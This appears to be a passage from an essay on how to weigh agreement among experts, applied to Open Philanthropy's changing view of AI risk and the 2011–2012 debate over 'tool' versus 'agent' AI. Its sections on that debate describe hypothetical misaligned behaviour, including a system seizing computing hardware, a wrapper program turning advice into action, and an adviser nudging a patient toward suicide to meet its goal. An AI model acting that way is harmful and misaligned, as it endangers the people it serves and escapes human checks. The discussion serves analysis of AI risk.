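Goldman accepted that a layperson might often presume some independence among scientists, because scientists are supposed to criticise each other. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that people should assume independence until they have evidence against it. That default helps little with the 2016 case, because Open Philanthropy's own documents record the meetings, shared books and former employers.

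### Ten people who agree

Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 9, and ten people each have a 0.6 probability of endorsing it if it is true and a 0.3 probability if it is false. All ten endorse it.

If they judged independently, the probability that all ten would agree is 0.6¹⁰ (about 0.00605) if the claim is true and 0.3¹⁰ (about 0.0000059) if it is false. Unanimity is therefore 1,024 times as likely if the claim is true. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 1,024:9, making the claim more than 99% likely.

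If ten people agree on a claim but nine of them copied the first, their agreement reflects only one judgment. Unanimity then has a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, and this likelihood ratio of 2 raises the claim's probability from 10% to 18%.

Usually nobody knows which of these happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten follow a single source, which endorses the claim with the same 0.6 and 0.3, and a 90% chance that they judged independently. Then:

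- if the claim is true, the probability of unanimity is 0.9 × 0.00605 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.0654;
- if it is false, it is 0.9 × 0.0000059 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.0300.

The ratio is about 2.2. A one-in-ten suspicion of copying has removed nearly all the value of nine of the ten voices.

| Chance that all ten follow one source | Likelihood ratio of ten endorsements | Probability that the claim is true |
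|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22 | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.0 | 31% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 20% |
| Certain | 2 | 18% |

The collapse happens because unanimity is evidence of copying. Ten independent people with these tendencies would all say yes about six times in a thousand if the claim were true and six times in a million if it were false. Ten people repeating a single source would all say yes 60% of the time if it were true and 30% if it were false. Seeing ten out of ten agree therefore raises the chance that they share a source from 10% to about 98%.

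With a 10% chance of a common source, unanimous agreement is strongest as evidence when it comes from four people, with a ratio of about 4.7. Each further supporter lowers the ratio, and an eleventh takes it from 2.18 to 2.11. A split of seven against three has a ratio of about 24 and raises the probability of the claim to 73%, because people following one source would not have split.

Real groups are messier than this example because some members copy while others think for themselves. A seven-to-three split could consist of one person, six who copied that person, and three who disagreed. The example also assumes that copying is as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. Even so, once a group is fairly large, learning how its members came to agree is more useful than finding another member.

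### Can a follower's opinion be evidence?

Most philosophers who write about disagreement accept something like Goldman's conclusion. Adam Elga called it completely uncontroversial that an extra opinion should sway people only to the extent that it is independent of opinions they have already counted. Thomas Kelly, who disagrees with Elga about much else in this debate, wrote in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010) that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". His example is that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high in recent decades. Alves and Posselt quote this example in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, their Portuguese survey of the debate.

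In the abstract of *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he says that dependent opinions can add something and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the objection with the example of weather forecasting. People who repeat a forecaster's predictions may know nothing about the weather and still be good judges of forecasters. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record choose to rely on her, a stranger has more reason to believe her.

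Suppose a stranger thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good or useless. A good forecaster endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and a useless one endorses half of each. Her endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3. Now add a follower who never looks at the sky, but who follows good forecasters 90% of the time and useless ones 30%. The combined ratio is 0.48 to 0.12, or 4. A second follower who judges forecasters equally well and independently raises it to about 6. More such followers cannot raise it above 9, which is the ratio the forecaster's endorsement alone would have for someone certain that she was good.

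Coady is therefore right that a follower can add evidence, though in this example the follower also passes Goldman's test. Good forecasters are right more often, so the follower is more likely to agree with a forecaster when she is right. The followers are vouching for the source, which can support the claim only up to a point. They also need some way to judge the source. Weather forecasters are wrong in public every week, but people who trusted Bostrom had no such record to check.

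Jennifer Lackey attacked the principle from another side in a 2013 paper. She distinguished people who rely on a source blindly from people who rely on it autonomously, by assessing its reliability, watching for contrary evidence and comparing its claims with what they already believe. She argued that a dependent opinion counts for something if the reliance is autonomous. If the reliance is blind, the opinion counts for nothing, but in her view that is because the person is irrational, so no principle about dependence is needed to explain it.

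Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), replied with a case about telling the sex of chickens. Millions of people use a method based on how a chicken struts, and one woman, Dawn, uses a method based on how it moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a passing chicken female, and the millions judge it male. An onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions are in effect reporting one result. Yet the millions are not irrational or copying anyone, and they may never have met.

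Barnett concluded that one opinion depends completely on another if someone who knew how the two people form their opinions could have been certain in advance that the second would match the first. When Chad copies Beth's exam answers without thinking, anyone who knows his habits can predict his answers from hers. If Chad copies Beth only after deciding that she is reliable, his agreement gives new information to someone who does not yet know what he decided. It adds nothing for someone who already knows, because the agreement only reveals that decision.

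Goldman's inequality handles one of Barnett's own cases better than Barnett's account does. Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, so he is not completely dependent on her. But he agrees with her five times out of six whether she is right or wrong, so he is a non-discriminating reflector in Goldman's terms. Barnett has to explain separately that Chad's remaining independence comes only from the die.

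### The listener who could have said no

The best defense of people who took the AI argument from MIRI or Bostrom is that hearing an argument is different from copying an answer. Nearly everything anyone believes about science came from somebody else. If a competent person who would probably have spotted a serious flaw in an argument hears it and accepts it, that is evidence that the argument has no such flaw. This is Goldman's second route and Lackey's autonomous reliance, and Barnett accepts it too.

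In his exam example, Beth is right five times out of six, so her answer alone deserves about 83% confidence. If Chad is just as good and works independently, his agreement raises that to about 96%. If Chad instead checks Beth's answer, catching half of her mistakes and never spoiling a correct answer, he agrees with her every time she is right and half the time she is wrong. His agreement then doubles the odds that she is right from 5:1 to 10:1, or 91%. That is a substantial gain, though well short of what a second independent solver would provide.

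How much a listener's agreement counts depends on how likely they were to disagree. When someone finds an argument convincing, Barnett asks how likely that person was to accept a good argument and how likely they were to accept a bad one. If the speaker is very charismatic, both probabilities may be close to 1, and the agreement adds little. If the listener tends to resist that speaker, agreement adds more.

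Karnofsky's agreement counts for less than this standard first suggests. He had resisted the argument for years, so nobody could have predicted with confidence that he would come round, but he changed his mind partly because he had the impression that other people took it seriously. In an example of Barnett's, Dawn looks at three friends' answers and adopts the most popular one. She may be more reliable than any of them, but anyone who has already seen their answers learns nothing from hers. To the extent that Karnofsky changed his mind because others had, counting him alongside them counts the same opinions twice.

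The reply is stronger for the technical advisers. Steinhardt and Amodei knew how learning systems worked and could have told Karnofsky if the argument about flawed goals misunderstood them. Someone merely repeating Bostrom would also have been unlikely to make Steinhardt's point about wrong facts and wrong values. But a machine-learning researcher can reject a bad account of how a system learns much more reliably than a bad account of how fast a civilisation would respond to trouble, and the 2016 case depended on both kinds of account.

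The people who heard the argument and rejected it also matter. Suppose 100 competent listeners hear it, each with the same 0.6 chance of accepting it if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, and 30 accept. That is the number to expect if the claim is false, though 30 supporters may sound impressive. About 45 would have to accept before the group's response counted in the claim's favour. People who find an argument unconvincing seldom write about it and rarely go to work for the organisations that promote it, so the list of supporters tends to be longer than the list of known sceptics whether or not the claim is true.

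### Agreement without any contact

Barnett's example of the chicken experts suggests that tracing who talked to whom is not enough to establish independence. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann argue more generally in *Independent Opinions?* (2013) that opinions formed in complete isolation can still be probabilistically dependent, because the same circumstances affect all the people who hold them. The most important example is evidence that everyone has seen. They distinguish four notions of independence, and which of them holds depends on the causes at work.

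In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about voting, now called the jury theorem. If voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, and judge independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises*, call the independence premise notoriously violated and blame it for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. From premises they consider defensible, they prove that large crowds are fallible but more likely to be right than small groups.

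Agreement among people who rely on the same evidence adds support for a claim, but only up to a limit. Suppose all the public evidence on a question points the right way with probability 0.8 and misleads with probability 0.2, and each person who studies it independently reads it correctly nine times out of ten. One person's endorsement is then about 2.8 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The ratio is about 3.8 for two endorsements and 4.0 for ten or a million. The extra readers remove the chance of misreading, but not the chance that the evidence itself misleads.

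People worried about AI risk in 2016 relied on much of the same evidence. For example, everyone who found the comparison between humans and their hominid ancestors suggestive was looking at the same historical case. So even a researcher who had never heard of Yudkowsky, and began to worry by thinking about human evolution, would have been only partly independent of him. New kinds of evidence, such as experiments on working systems, would increase how much agreement could count in a way that more people reading the old evidence would not.

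### Paying only the people who agree

Funding can make agreement uninformative even when everyone involved reached their view independently. Suppose that 60 of the 100 researchers in a field would accept a claim if it were true, and 30 would if it were false. If a funder picks ten researchers who already accept the claim, all ten will agree whether or not it is true. Their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence, however able and honest they are. The number of researchers in the whole field who accept the claim would be informative, but it cannot be learned from the list of grantees.

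Few funders select so strictly. If this funder were three times as likely to fund a researcher who accepts the claim as one who rejects it, a grantee would accept it with a probability of about 0.82 if the claim is true and 0.56 if it is false. The ratio would then be about 1.45, compared with 2 for a researcher picked at random. Ten such grantees who judged independently would have a combined ratio of about 42, compared with 1,024 for ten random researchers. How closely Open Philanthropy's grants fit either pattern depends on whom it funded and what they had said beforehand.

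Dissent from inside the funded group is still useful evidence. Suppose that after some years of paid work on the problem, a researcher abandons the claim with probability 0.05 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. One defection divides the odds that the claim is true by four. Each researcher who stays convinced multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, so it takes about eight of them to offset one defection.

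Fear of losing a grant increases this imbalance. If half of those who change their minds keep quiet about it, the chance of a public defection falls to 0.025 or 0.1, still a ratio of one to four. But each other person's silence becomes weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.08. A funder who wants its grantees' opinions to count as evidence should therefore make it easy for them to disagree, and should notice when one does.

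### How funding shifts a field without changing anyone's mind

The arithmetic so far treats the field as fixed. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) models how it changes over time, starting from a medical disaster.

In the 1970s and 1980s, doctors believed that drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the hypothesis, warned in 1979 that the drugs could make the irregularity worse and that most patients needed no treatment. Researchers around him tested drugs by counting deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the second group. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his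 contracts. Morganroth used the same methods before and after he worked with the companies, but their money let him publish a great deal, and he rose to positions of influence. By the late 1980s, suppression of irregular beats had become the standard measure. In 1989, a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they killed at least tens of thousands of people.

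Holman and Bruner wanted to know whether this could happen if money had no effect on anyone's judgment, so they built a simulation in which it has none by design. Each run has 20 researchers and two options, A and B. A, which stands for giving no drug, truly succeeds 50% of the time, and B, the drug, 45%. The simulation then goes round by round:

- Each researcher tries whichever option they currently think better, between 50 and 100 times depending on how productive they are. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
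- Researchers measure success differently. The programme draws each one's personal success rate for A and for B at random from a bell curve around the true figure, so someone whose method flatters the drug can honestly find that B works better.
- In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The newcomer who replaces them learns the methods of an existing researcher, and the more productive a researcher is, the more likely the newcomer is to learn from them.
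- The company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes B look better than it is by more than a set margin, 3 percentage points in the main runs. It pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round.

In the simulation, a field with more varied methods was less likely to settle on A, even with no company money. Company money lowered the chance further, and paying for 100 extra trials lowered it more than paying for 20. The money had no effect when all the researchers used the same methods, because the company had no reason to fund one over another. No researcher changed a belief because of a payment. The extra trials influenced colleagues immediately and later influenced who trained the next generation.

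They then added a public agency that funded the most productive researchers. This made things worse, because company money had helped the company's preferred researchers qualify. The field improved when the agency left company-funded trials out of its assessment. Readers assessing a field can similarly give less weight to a reputation that a funder's money helped to build.

The simulation shows that selection by funding can happen among honest and rational people. It gives no estimate of how often it happens, and 20 simulated researchers choosing between two treatments are very different from people debating future machines. In the AI case, the closest equivalent of a method is a view about what counts as a sign of danger. One researcher may be persuaded by a general argument about goal-seeking systems, while another wants to see a failure in an existing system. A funder persuaded by the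 general argument will tend to support people who use it, and their students will learn to use it too.

Open Philanthropy had no product to sell, and Karnofsky had worried about an echo chamber, but funding can shift a field's views without any bad motive. If the funder's preferred method is the better one, the shift moves the field towards the truth. A consensus that forms around a funder is therefore hard to interpret, because it would look much the same whether or not the funder was right. The same reasoning applies to the far larger number of AI researchers funded by companies with an interest in building the technology, so their lack of concern should be discounted in a similar way.

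The heart drug researchers eventually learned who was right from a trial that counted deaths, and many of the company-funded researchers played leading roles in it. Nobody can run such a trial on a catastrophe that has not happened, so a field studying one could stay wrong for longer.

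## The 2012 rejection of MIRI's case

For several years Karnofsky treated the lack of expert support for MIRI as evidence against its argument. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate MIRI, and on 11 May 2012 he explained in full why GiveWell would not recommend it. He posted his explanation, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of MIRI's supporters wrote. His colleagues agreed with the conclusion, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments. Amodei, Tuna and Beckstead commented on a draft, as did Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, who thought the complaints were either correct or wrong for reasons that MIRI had never clearly explained.

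As Karnofsky understood it, MIRI expected that within 20 to 100 years somebody might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It would act to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, so MIRI wanted to work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" one.

### The argument with Jaan Tallinn

The dispute had begun a year earlier. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, released an edited transcript of a call and six weeks of emails. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and compared his attitude to that of a patient with a terminal disease. Karnofsky thought MIRI's research was like designing Facebook before the internet existed, because people would first build better tools for thinking about intelligence that would make the earlier work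 obsolete. Amodei, who was also on the call, doubted the whole framework, and found "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they would probably not apply to whatever happened.

Karnofsky then asked why a computer that could predict the results of different actions could not simply report them. He called his proposal the Google Maps AGI and sketched it in a few lines of code:

1. Work out from the user's request what the user wants.
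2. Predict the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each outcome by how well it meets the request.
4. Show the user the best action and its likely consequences.

Nothing in the code carries out the action. Tallinn's first worry was that a powerful enough system might take over a great deal of computing hardware during the prediction step to answer a hard question. He also thought the arrangement was unstable, because anyone could attach a short "master" program that repeatedly queried the system for the best action and then performed it. His example was a program that kept requesting data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

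Karnofsky conceded that attaching such a program would probably be easy, but he thought a sensible owner would not want to. He worried more about what the owner would do with the advice. A greedy owner could ask for superweapons and take control of the world while the system did exactly as it was told. Karnofsky was therefore already considering in 2011 the misuse risk that Open Philanthropy later discussed with Amodei, though at the time he used it to argue that MIRI's work was irrelevant.

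By late June, Karnofsky and Tallinn had narrowed their disagreement to a few probabilities. Tallinn thought Karnofsky's position required at least 99% confidence that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a different kind. Tallinn thought the probability of all three was less than 10%. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his view but was close enough. He thought it most likely that more specialised AI would overtake MIRI's work before anyone built an AGI.

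### Untested designs and unlikely scenarios

Karnofsky's first objection in 2012 was that even a carefully designed Friendly AGI would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of a catastrophe above 90% if MIRI switched it on, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design and found no flaw. Cryptographers still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice, and the AGI's designers would have no chance to experiment first. The proof might be wrong, the goal might be disastrous in an unforeseen way, or the machine might have a faulty picture of the world.

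In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, published in June, Yudkowsky (2012) agreed that a proof alone would not make a machine safe, and that most goals that look plausible at first would kill people. But he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many able people would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated, but only finitely so. This was a fair challenge to Karnofsky's 90% figure, for which he admitted he had no tight argument. It did not address the point about testing, which Karnofsky considered the main problem.

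Karnofsky also thought MIRI's scenario combined too many specific assumptions. For MIRI's work to matter, AI would have to jump suddenly to general intelligence, and "Friendliness" would have to be something separate from ability. The two often go together in ordinary software. His impression was that programmers could judge Siri's intelligence only by how much it helped people. He thought there was an over 90% chance that MIRI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

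Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, replied that a research team would not commit itself to one scenario, and that part of its job would be to learn which work was likely to stay relevant. This weakened the objection, but Karnofsky thought it created another problem, because a donor can check whether an organisation is completing a narrow task, whereas one with a broad mission has to be impressive enough to earn trust without such checks.

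He listed other doubts, such as whether AGI would arrive soon enough to matter or would be as powerful as MIRI expected. People had already discussed these doubts a fair amount, and if they had been his only objections, he would have found MIRI's case strong enough to justify investment.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought the objection MIRI had most neglected was the one he had put to Tallinn. In the 2012 version, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. All the software Karnofsky knew of could run as a tool, so he thought people should picture AGI that way by default. A tool could even help people design a safe agent, through experiments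 that MIRI's plan did not allow.

He anticipated the usual replies. If a system improved itself, its programmers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and still have a tool. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. Anyone who built an agent to beat their rivals would already be ignoring ordinary caution, so they would probably ignore Friendliness theory too.

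Yudkowsky thought most of the difficulty lay in steps that the sketch described in a few words. A real planner cannot check every possible action, so the plan it finds depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. Showing the reasons for a plan is also hard. A chess program's reason for recommending a move is a search through billions of positions, and a person may be unable to verify that a recommended DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer.

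An example he took from a LessWrong commenter shows that asking for plans people can understand does not solve the problem. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system predicts that the patient will commit suicide if told that death is certain and soon, which would get rid of the disease at no cost, so it gives that reply. The system has only given advice, but its score depends on how people react to the advice.

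Yudkowsky also denied that most software is like Google Maps. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, and a car adjusts its own fuel mixture. People notice the software that asks for their input, but asking is often too slow or not worth the trouble.

In the comments, Karnofsky offered a more precise proposal using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best plan, print it and answer questions about it, and people would adjust the program until the plan looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts what it will observe by combining a vast number of possible programs, and nobody would know what their internal representations meant. AIXI also maximises a score defined on its own observations, so it could not represent a goal about the outside world.

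These replies made it hard to believe that a tool would be safe simply because it only gives advice, and they gave good reasons to think that its builders would need skills like those MIRI wanted to develop. But they did not show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent. A person who reads a plan before acting on it can still reject a bad one, at least when the flaw is visible.

### Doubts about the organisation

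Karnofsky would have hesitated even if he had accepted the whole argument. He found no sign that MIRI's staff were especially suited to their task, and he thought they avoided tests of their ability, such as commercially useful inventions. They and their supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he did not see the achievements he would expect as evidence. The staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. MIRI also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

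Muehlhauser accepted much of this. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he listed changes since September 2011, including a donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and regular checks on the bank accounts. Many of these came from a beginner's guide to running non-profits, and he said a lack of money had not delayed them. When he joined as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable asking anyone to donate.

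He also pointed to MIRI's achievements. Yudkowsky had written the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality, and a popular Harry Potter story, and MIRI's annual Singularity Summit had drawn people such as the philosopher David Chalmers. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough. The replies therefore answered the complaints about basic management better than the complaint about talent. In 2016, Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's judgment that MIRI's operations had improved, which he counted among the lesser reasons for changing his mind.

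### Small chances and enormous stakes

Supporters often told Karnofsky that MIRI deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. He rejected this as a form of Pascal's mugging, citing his earlier posts on the subject. Their central idea, which he set out on GiveWell's blog in August 2011, is to treat an estimate of a charity's value as a measurement with a margin of error.

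Suppose the value of charities follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a rough calculation estimates one charity's value at 1,000. If the error in that calculation also has a standard deviation of 1,000, Bayes' rule gives a best estimate of about 1.001. If the standard deviation of the error is only 10, the best estimate rises to about 10.9. A very high estimate should therefore barely change one's view of a charity when the calculation behind it is very uncertain.

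The result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, which makes a charity 1,000 times better than average practically impossible from the start. If a few charities are that good, as his later case for hits-based giving assumed, the correction is much smaller.

Yudkowsky made a different criticism in the comments under Muehlhauser's reply, arguing that a claim is not improbable just because its consequences would be enormous. Global warming would affect everyone, but standard physics predicts that carbon dioxide traps heat, so nobody should demand extraordinary evidence before believing in it. He also separated the claim that people should reduce existential risk from the claim that MIRI was the most efficient way to do it. Karnofsky's objection to tiny probabilities applies better to the second claim.

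Karnofsky disagreed mainly with MIRI's supporters about the argument from tiny probabilities, since he noted in 2012 that MIRI's leaders also rejected it. He later said that a conversation in January 2014 helped persuade him that their standard was close to his own. Some differences remained. *Conversation on Existential Risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) begins with a disagreement over whether to focus on global catastrophes in general, as Karnofsky preferred, or on existential risks in particular.

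### What the experts' silence showed

Karnofsky thought that if MIRI's claims were as important as they seemed and it had argued them well, it should have won more impressive endorsements. He knew that the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported MIRI, but he had seen no public statement in which either agreed with its specific views.

In Open Philanthropy's 2016 account, Karnofsky explained that he had assumed an important subject would have a community of recognised experts. Since these experts did not endorse MIRI, he inferred that they probably had strong counterarguments they were not bothering to publish. His best guess was that these concerned the difference between tools and agents. The guess seemed more plausible because friends in technical fields often found the tool idea intuitive, and his assumption that the experts existed made him more confident in the objection.

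This kind of inference can be sound. Suppose a qualified person who studies a claim carefully will publicly endorse it with probability 0.3 if there is no strong counterargument, and 0.02 if there is one. If ten such people study it independently and none endorses it, their silence is about 29 times as likely if a strong counterargument exists (0.98¹⁰ divided by 0.7¹⁰). Starting from even odds, that makes a counterargument about 97% likely. If only one person has studied the claim, the ratio is 1.4. If nobody has, the ratio is 1 and the silence is not evidence.

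Whether people would say that they agreed matters almost as much. If fear of looking foolish cuts the first probability from 0.3 to 0.05, ten readers' silence also has a ratio of only about 1.4. Karnofsky began to see both problems after he moved to San Francisco in 2013. His friends' colleagues in machine learning were mostly uninterested in MIRI's subjects, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

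Experts had not been entirely silent in 2012 either. Tallinn had told Karnofsky on the 2011 call that Moshe Looks, who led AGI development at Google, had publicly urged AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky. Karnofsky's post discusses Thiel and Kurzweil but does not mention Looks, arguably the more relevant supporter. Yudkowsky pointed out that the leading AI textbook had three and a half pages on Friendly AI and AI risk. The philosopher Chalmers was replying in *The Singularity* to 26 commentaries on his article about a rapid rise to superintelligence. Some of this interest depended on MIRI, since Muehlhauser credited its Summit with bringing Chalmers in. But contact with MIRI does not disqualify these people, because the test was whether qualified people would endorse the argument once they had heard it.

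Yudkowsky also argued from silence, saying that tool AI could not be as obvious a solution as Karnofsky thought because prominent AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not proposed it. He did not claim that their silence showed the idea was wrong, which would have been much harder to support. One commenter replied that the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins did expect AI to develop as a tool.

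Karnofsky abandoned his inference after the reception of *Superintelligence* and the 2015 conference. He concluded that no academic field could be considered expert on these risks, because the risks combine technical and social questions that belong to no particular branch of computer science. If so, computer scientists would have been silent whether or not MIRI was right. He decided to give more weight to arguments that attract serious attention in the effective altruism community, although that community is less likely to hear from sceptics.

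### Why the tool objection weakened

He also came to doubt that tools would be easy to build. As he learned more about machine learning, he saw that reinforcement learning might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. A system trained that way already chooses actions, and its designers need not have it explain them. Deep learning, which trains networks of very many adjustable numbers, seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers. A tool loses much of the advantage he had claimed for it if nobody can inspect its reasons. He did not give up on the approach, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

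These reasons came only partly from outside MIRI and FHI. In 2011 Tallinn had already argued that a system that maximises a quantity is easier to program than one that settles for enough of it, and Yudkowsky's 2012 reply about AIXI concerned opacity. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2016 that he had known of both possibilities and had thought them unlikely. He changed his mind because of the excitement around deep learning and reinforcement learning, which owed nothing to either institute. Machine learning thus supplied evidence for hypotheses that MIRI's side had already proposed. This is better confirmation than hearing the same argument again would have been, though excitement about a method is a weak guide to which kind of system will work best.

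### The objection and the agents of 2025 and 2026

The AI agents that companies now sell resemble the design that Karnofsky and Tallinn argued about. Each is built around a language model, which learns mainly by predicting text that people wrote. The model is similar to what Karnofsky imagined in 2011, a human-like prediction algorithm running on better hardware with more data. An ordinary program does nearly everything Tallinn's master program needed to do: it passes the model's proposed action to a computer, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step.

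Karnofsky was right that a very capable system could begin as something that answers questions, and that acting can be a separate step, since many coding agents can ask for approval before they run a command. But he wrongly expected that owners would feel little temptation to connect a system to the world, and would do so only when they were very confident it was safe. Companies compete to sell agents that work for longer without supervision, because waiting for a person at every step removes much of the benefit. Yudkowsky anticipated this better when he pointed out the drawbacks of relying on human advice.

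Trial and error also turned out to matter more than Karnofsky expected. In 2011 he doubted that it could produce a general intelligence, because that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the world. Developers avoided the problem by first training models on human writing, then using reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing software, where a program can check the result.

This leaves open whether a tool would be safer. A language model that only answers questions has fewer ways to do damage than the same model with access to a company's computers. But the user of a tool also needs to know why it recommends a plan. Today's models can give their reasons in plain English, though nobody can yet be sure those reasons produced the answer.

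## The reception of Superintelligence and the 2015 conference

In 2012 Karnofsky had assumed that computer scientists who ignored MIRI had good reasons. By early 2015 he thought most of them had never engaged with the question. In Open Philanthropy's September 2016 account, he called this the most important factor in his change of mind about AI risk.

Learning that experts have no rebuttal is different from learning a reason to believe an argument. In the earlier example, the silence of ten experts raised the chance of a strong counterargument from 50% to 97%. If none of the ten had looked at the argument, the chance returns only to 50%. Much of what Karnofsky learned in 2014 and 2015 likewise removed a reason for doubt without adding support. Some of the rest gave him a new reason to believe, and some repeated Bostrom's argument in someone else's words.

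| What happened | New reason to believe the argument | Sign that experts had no strong rebuttal | Repetition of MIRI or Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with Mitchell and Dietterich, 2014 | None; both had doubts | Some | No |
| Talk with Russell, 2014 | His point about rewards | Some | Partly |
| Public praise for *Superintelligence* | None | Weak | Mostly |
| Reports that the book's points were new to researchers | None | Strong, though second-hand | No |
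| The Edge.org discussion | Russell's point about optimisation | Weak | Partly |
| The Puerto Rico conference and open letter | Little | Moderate | Partly |

### Three computer scientists in 2014

MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), the edited transcript of Karnofsky's January 2014 meeting with MIRI's staff, is 41 pages long. His colleagues' notes on their conversations with three computer scientists in the following months are only a few pages each.

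Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the least worried. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014*, he said advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, and was less serious than computer viruses or the handling of private data. He thought researchers had few incentives to build an AI that might threaten society. In the very long run, he could imagine an accident if systems like his Never-Ending Language Learner began to act on the world and became harder to understand.

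Mitchell's point about incentives applies to people who want to build something dangerous. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried about systems that people build because they are useful, and nine days after Mitchell's interview, Russell told the same interviewers, Berger and Steinhardt, that a marginally better algorithm could be worth billions of dollars. Berger and Steinhardt had asked Mitchell about extremely intelligent systems in general, and cited a section of Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook as an example of the concern. The notes record no discussion of flawed goals. Mitchell evidently had no detailed rebuttal ready, but nobody had presented the full argument to him.

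Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University did not rule out a runaway chain of self-improvement, but saw no evidence that one was likely. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* gives memory as his main reason. He had worked on CALO, a learning assistant funded by the American military's research agency, which filled its disks after about a week. Few researchers were studying how a machine should forget. This is a good reason not to expect a runaway system soon, but more storage or better forgetting could remove the obstacle. Dietterich also favoured grants for safety research, and meetings of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and economists to discuss it.

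Dietterich had already sat on a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008–09, convened by Eric Horvitz, then president of the main American association of AI researchers. The panellists were sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", but thought it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify complex systems. Dietterich found the meeting interesting but short of concrete results. Some experts had therefore looked at one part of the argument and doubted it, but had not produced a rebuttal that others could examine. Karnofsky did not discuss this panel in his 2016 account.

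In June, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger, 2014) ranked AI third among the candidates, behind biosecurity and geoengineering. Most academic AI researchers seemed unconcerned about powerful autonomous agents, and Berger was inclined to defer to them. He named MIRI and Russell as exceptions. But he had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that justified the majority's view, and he thought it could be valuable to pay for one, even if it showed that the majority was right. Such an assessment would have tested the majority's view better than an open letter, because the assessors would have had to give reasons.

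In a note added to Berger's post, Karnofsky wrote that he was considerably more hopeful about the cause and thought the stakes were large enough to justify work even if it was fairly unlikely to make a difference. He guessed that the lack of activity did not reflect "justified confidence that action is not needed now". He wrote this before *Superintelligence* came out, so the book and the conference strengthened a view he was already leaning towards.

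### What Russell had already heard

Karnofsky listed Russell's agreement that there was a "value alignment problem" among the reactions to the book. Yet Russell had expressed the same concern to GiveWell in February 2014, months before publication, so his agreement can't have been a response to reading it. He was also no stranger to the people who made the argument:

- In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, where he cited Bostrom's paperclip argument, he also recommended Bostrom as someone to talk to.
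- He was on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre for existential risk, which Tallinn had co-founded.
- His textbook already discussed Friendly AI, as Yudkowsky had pointed out to Karnofsky in 2012.
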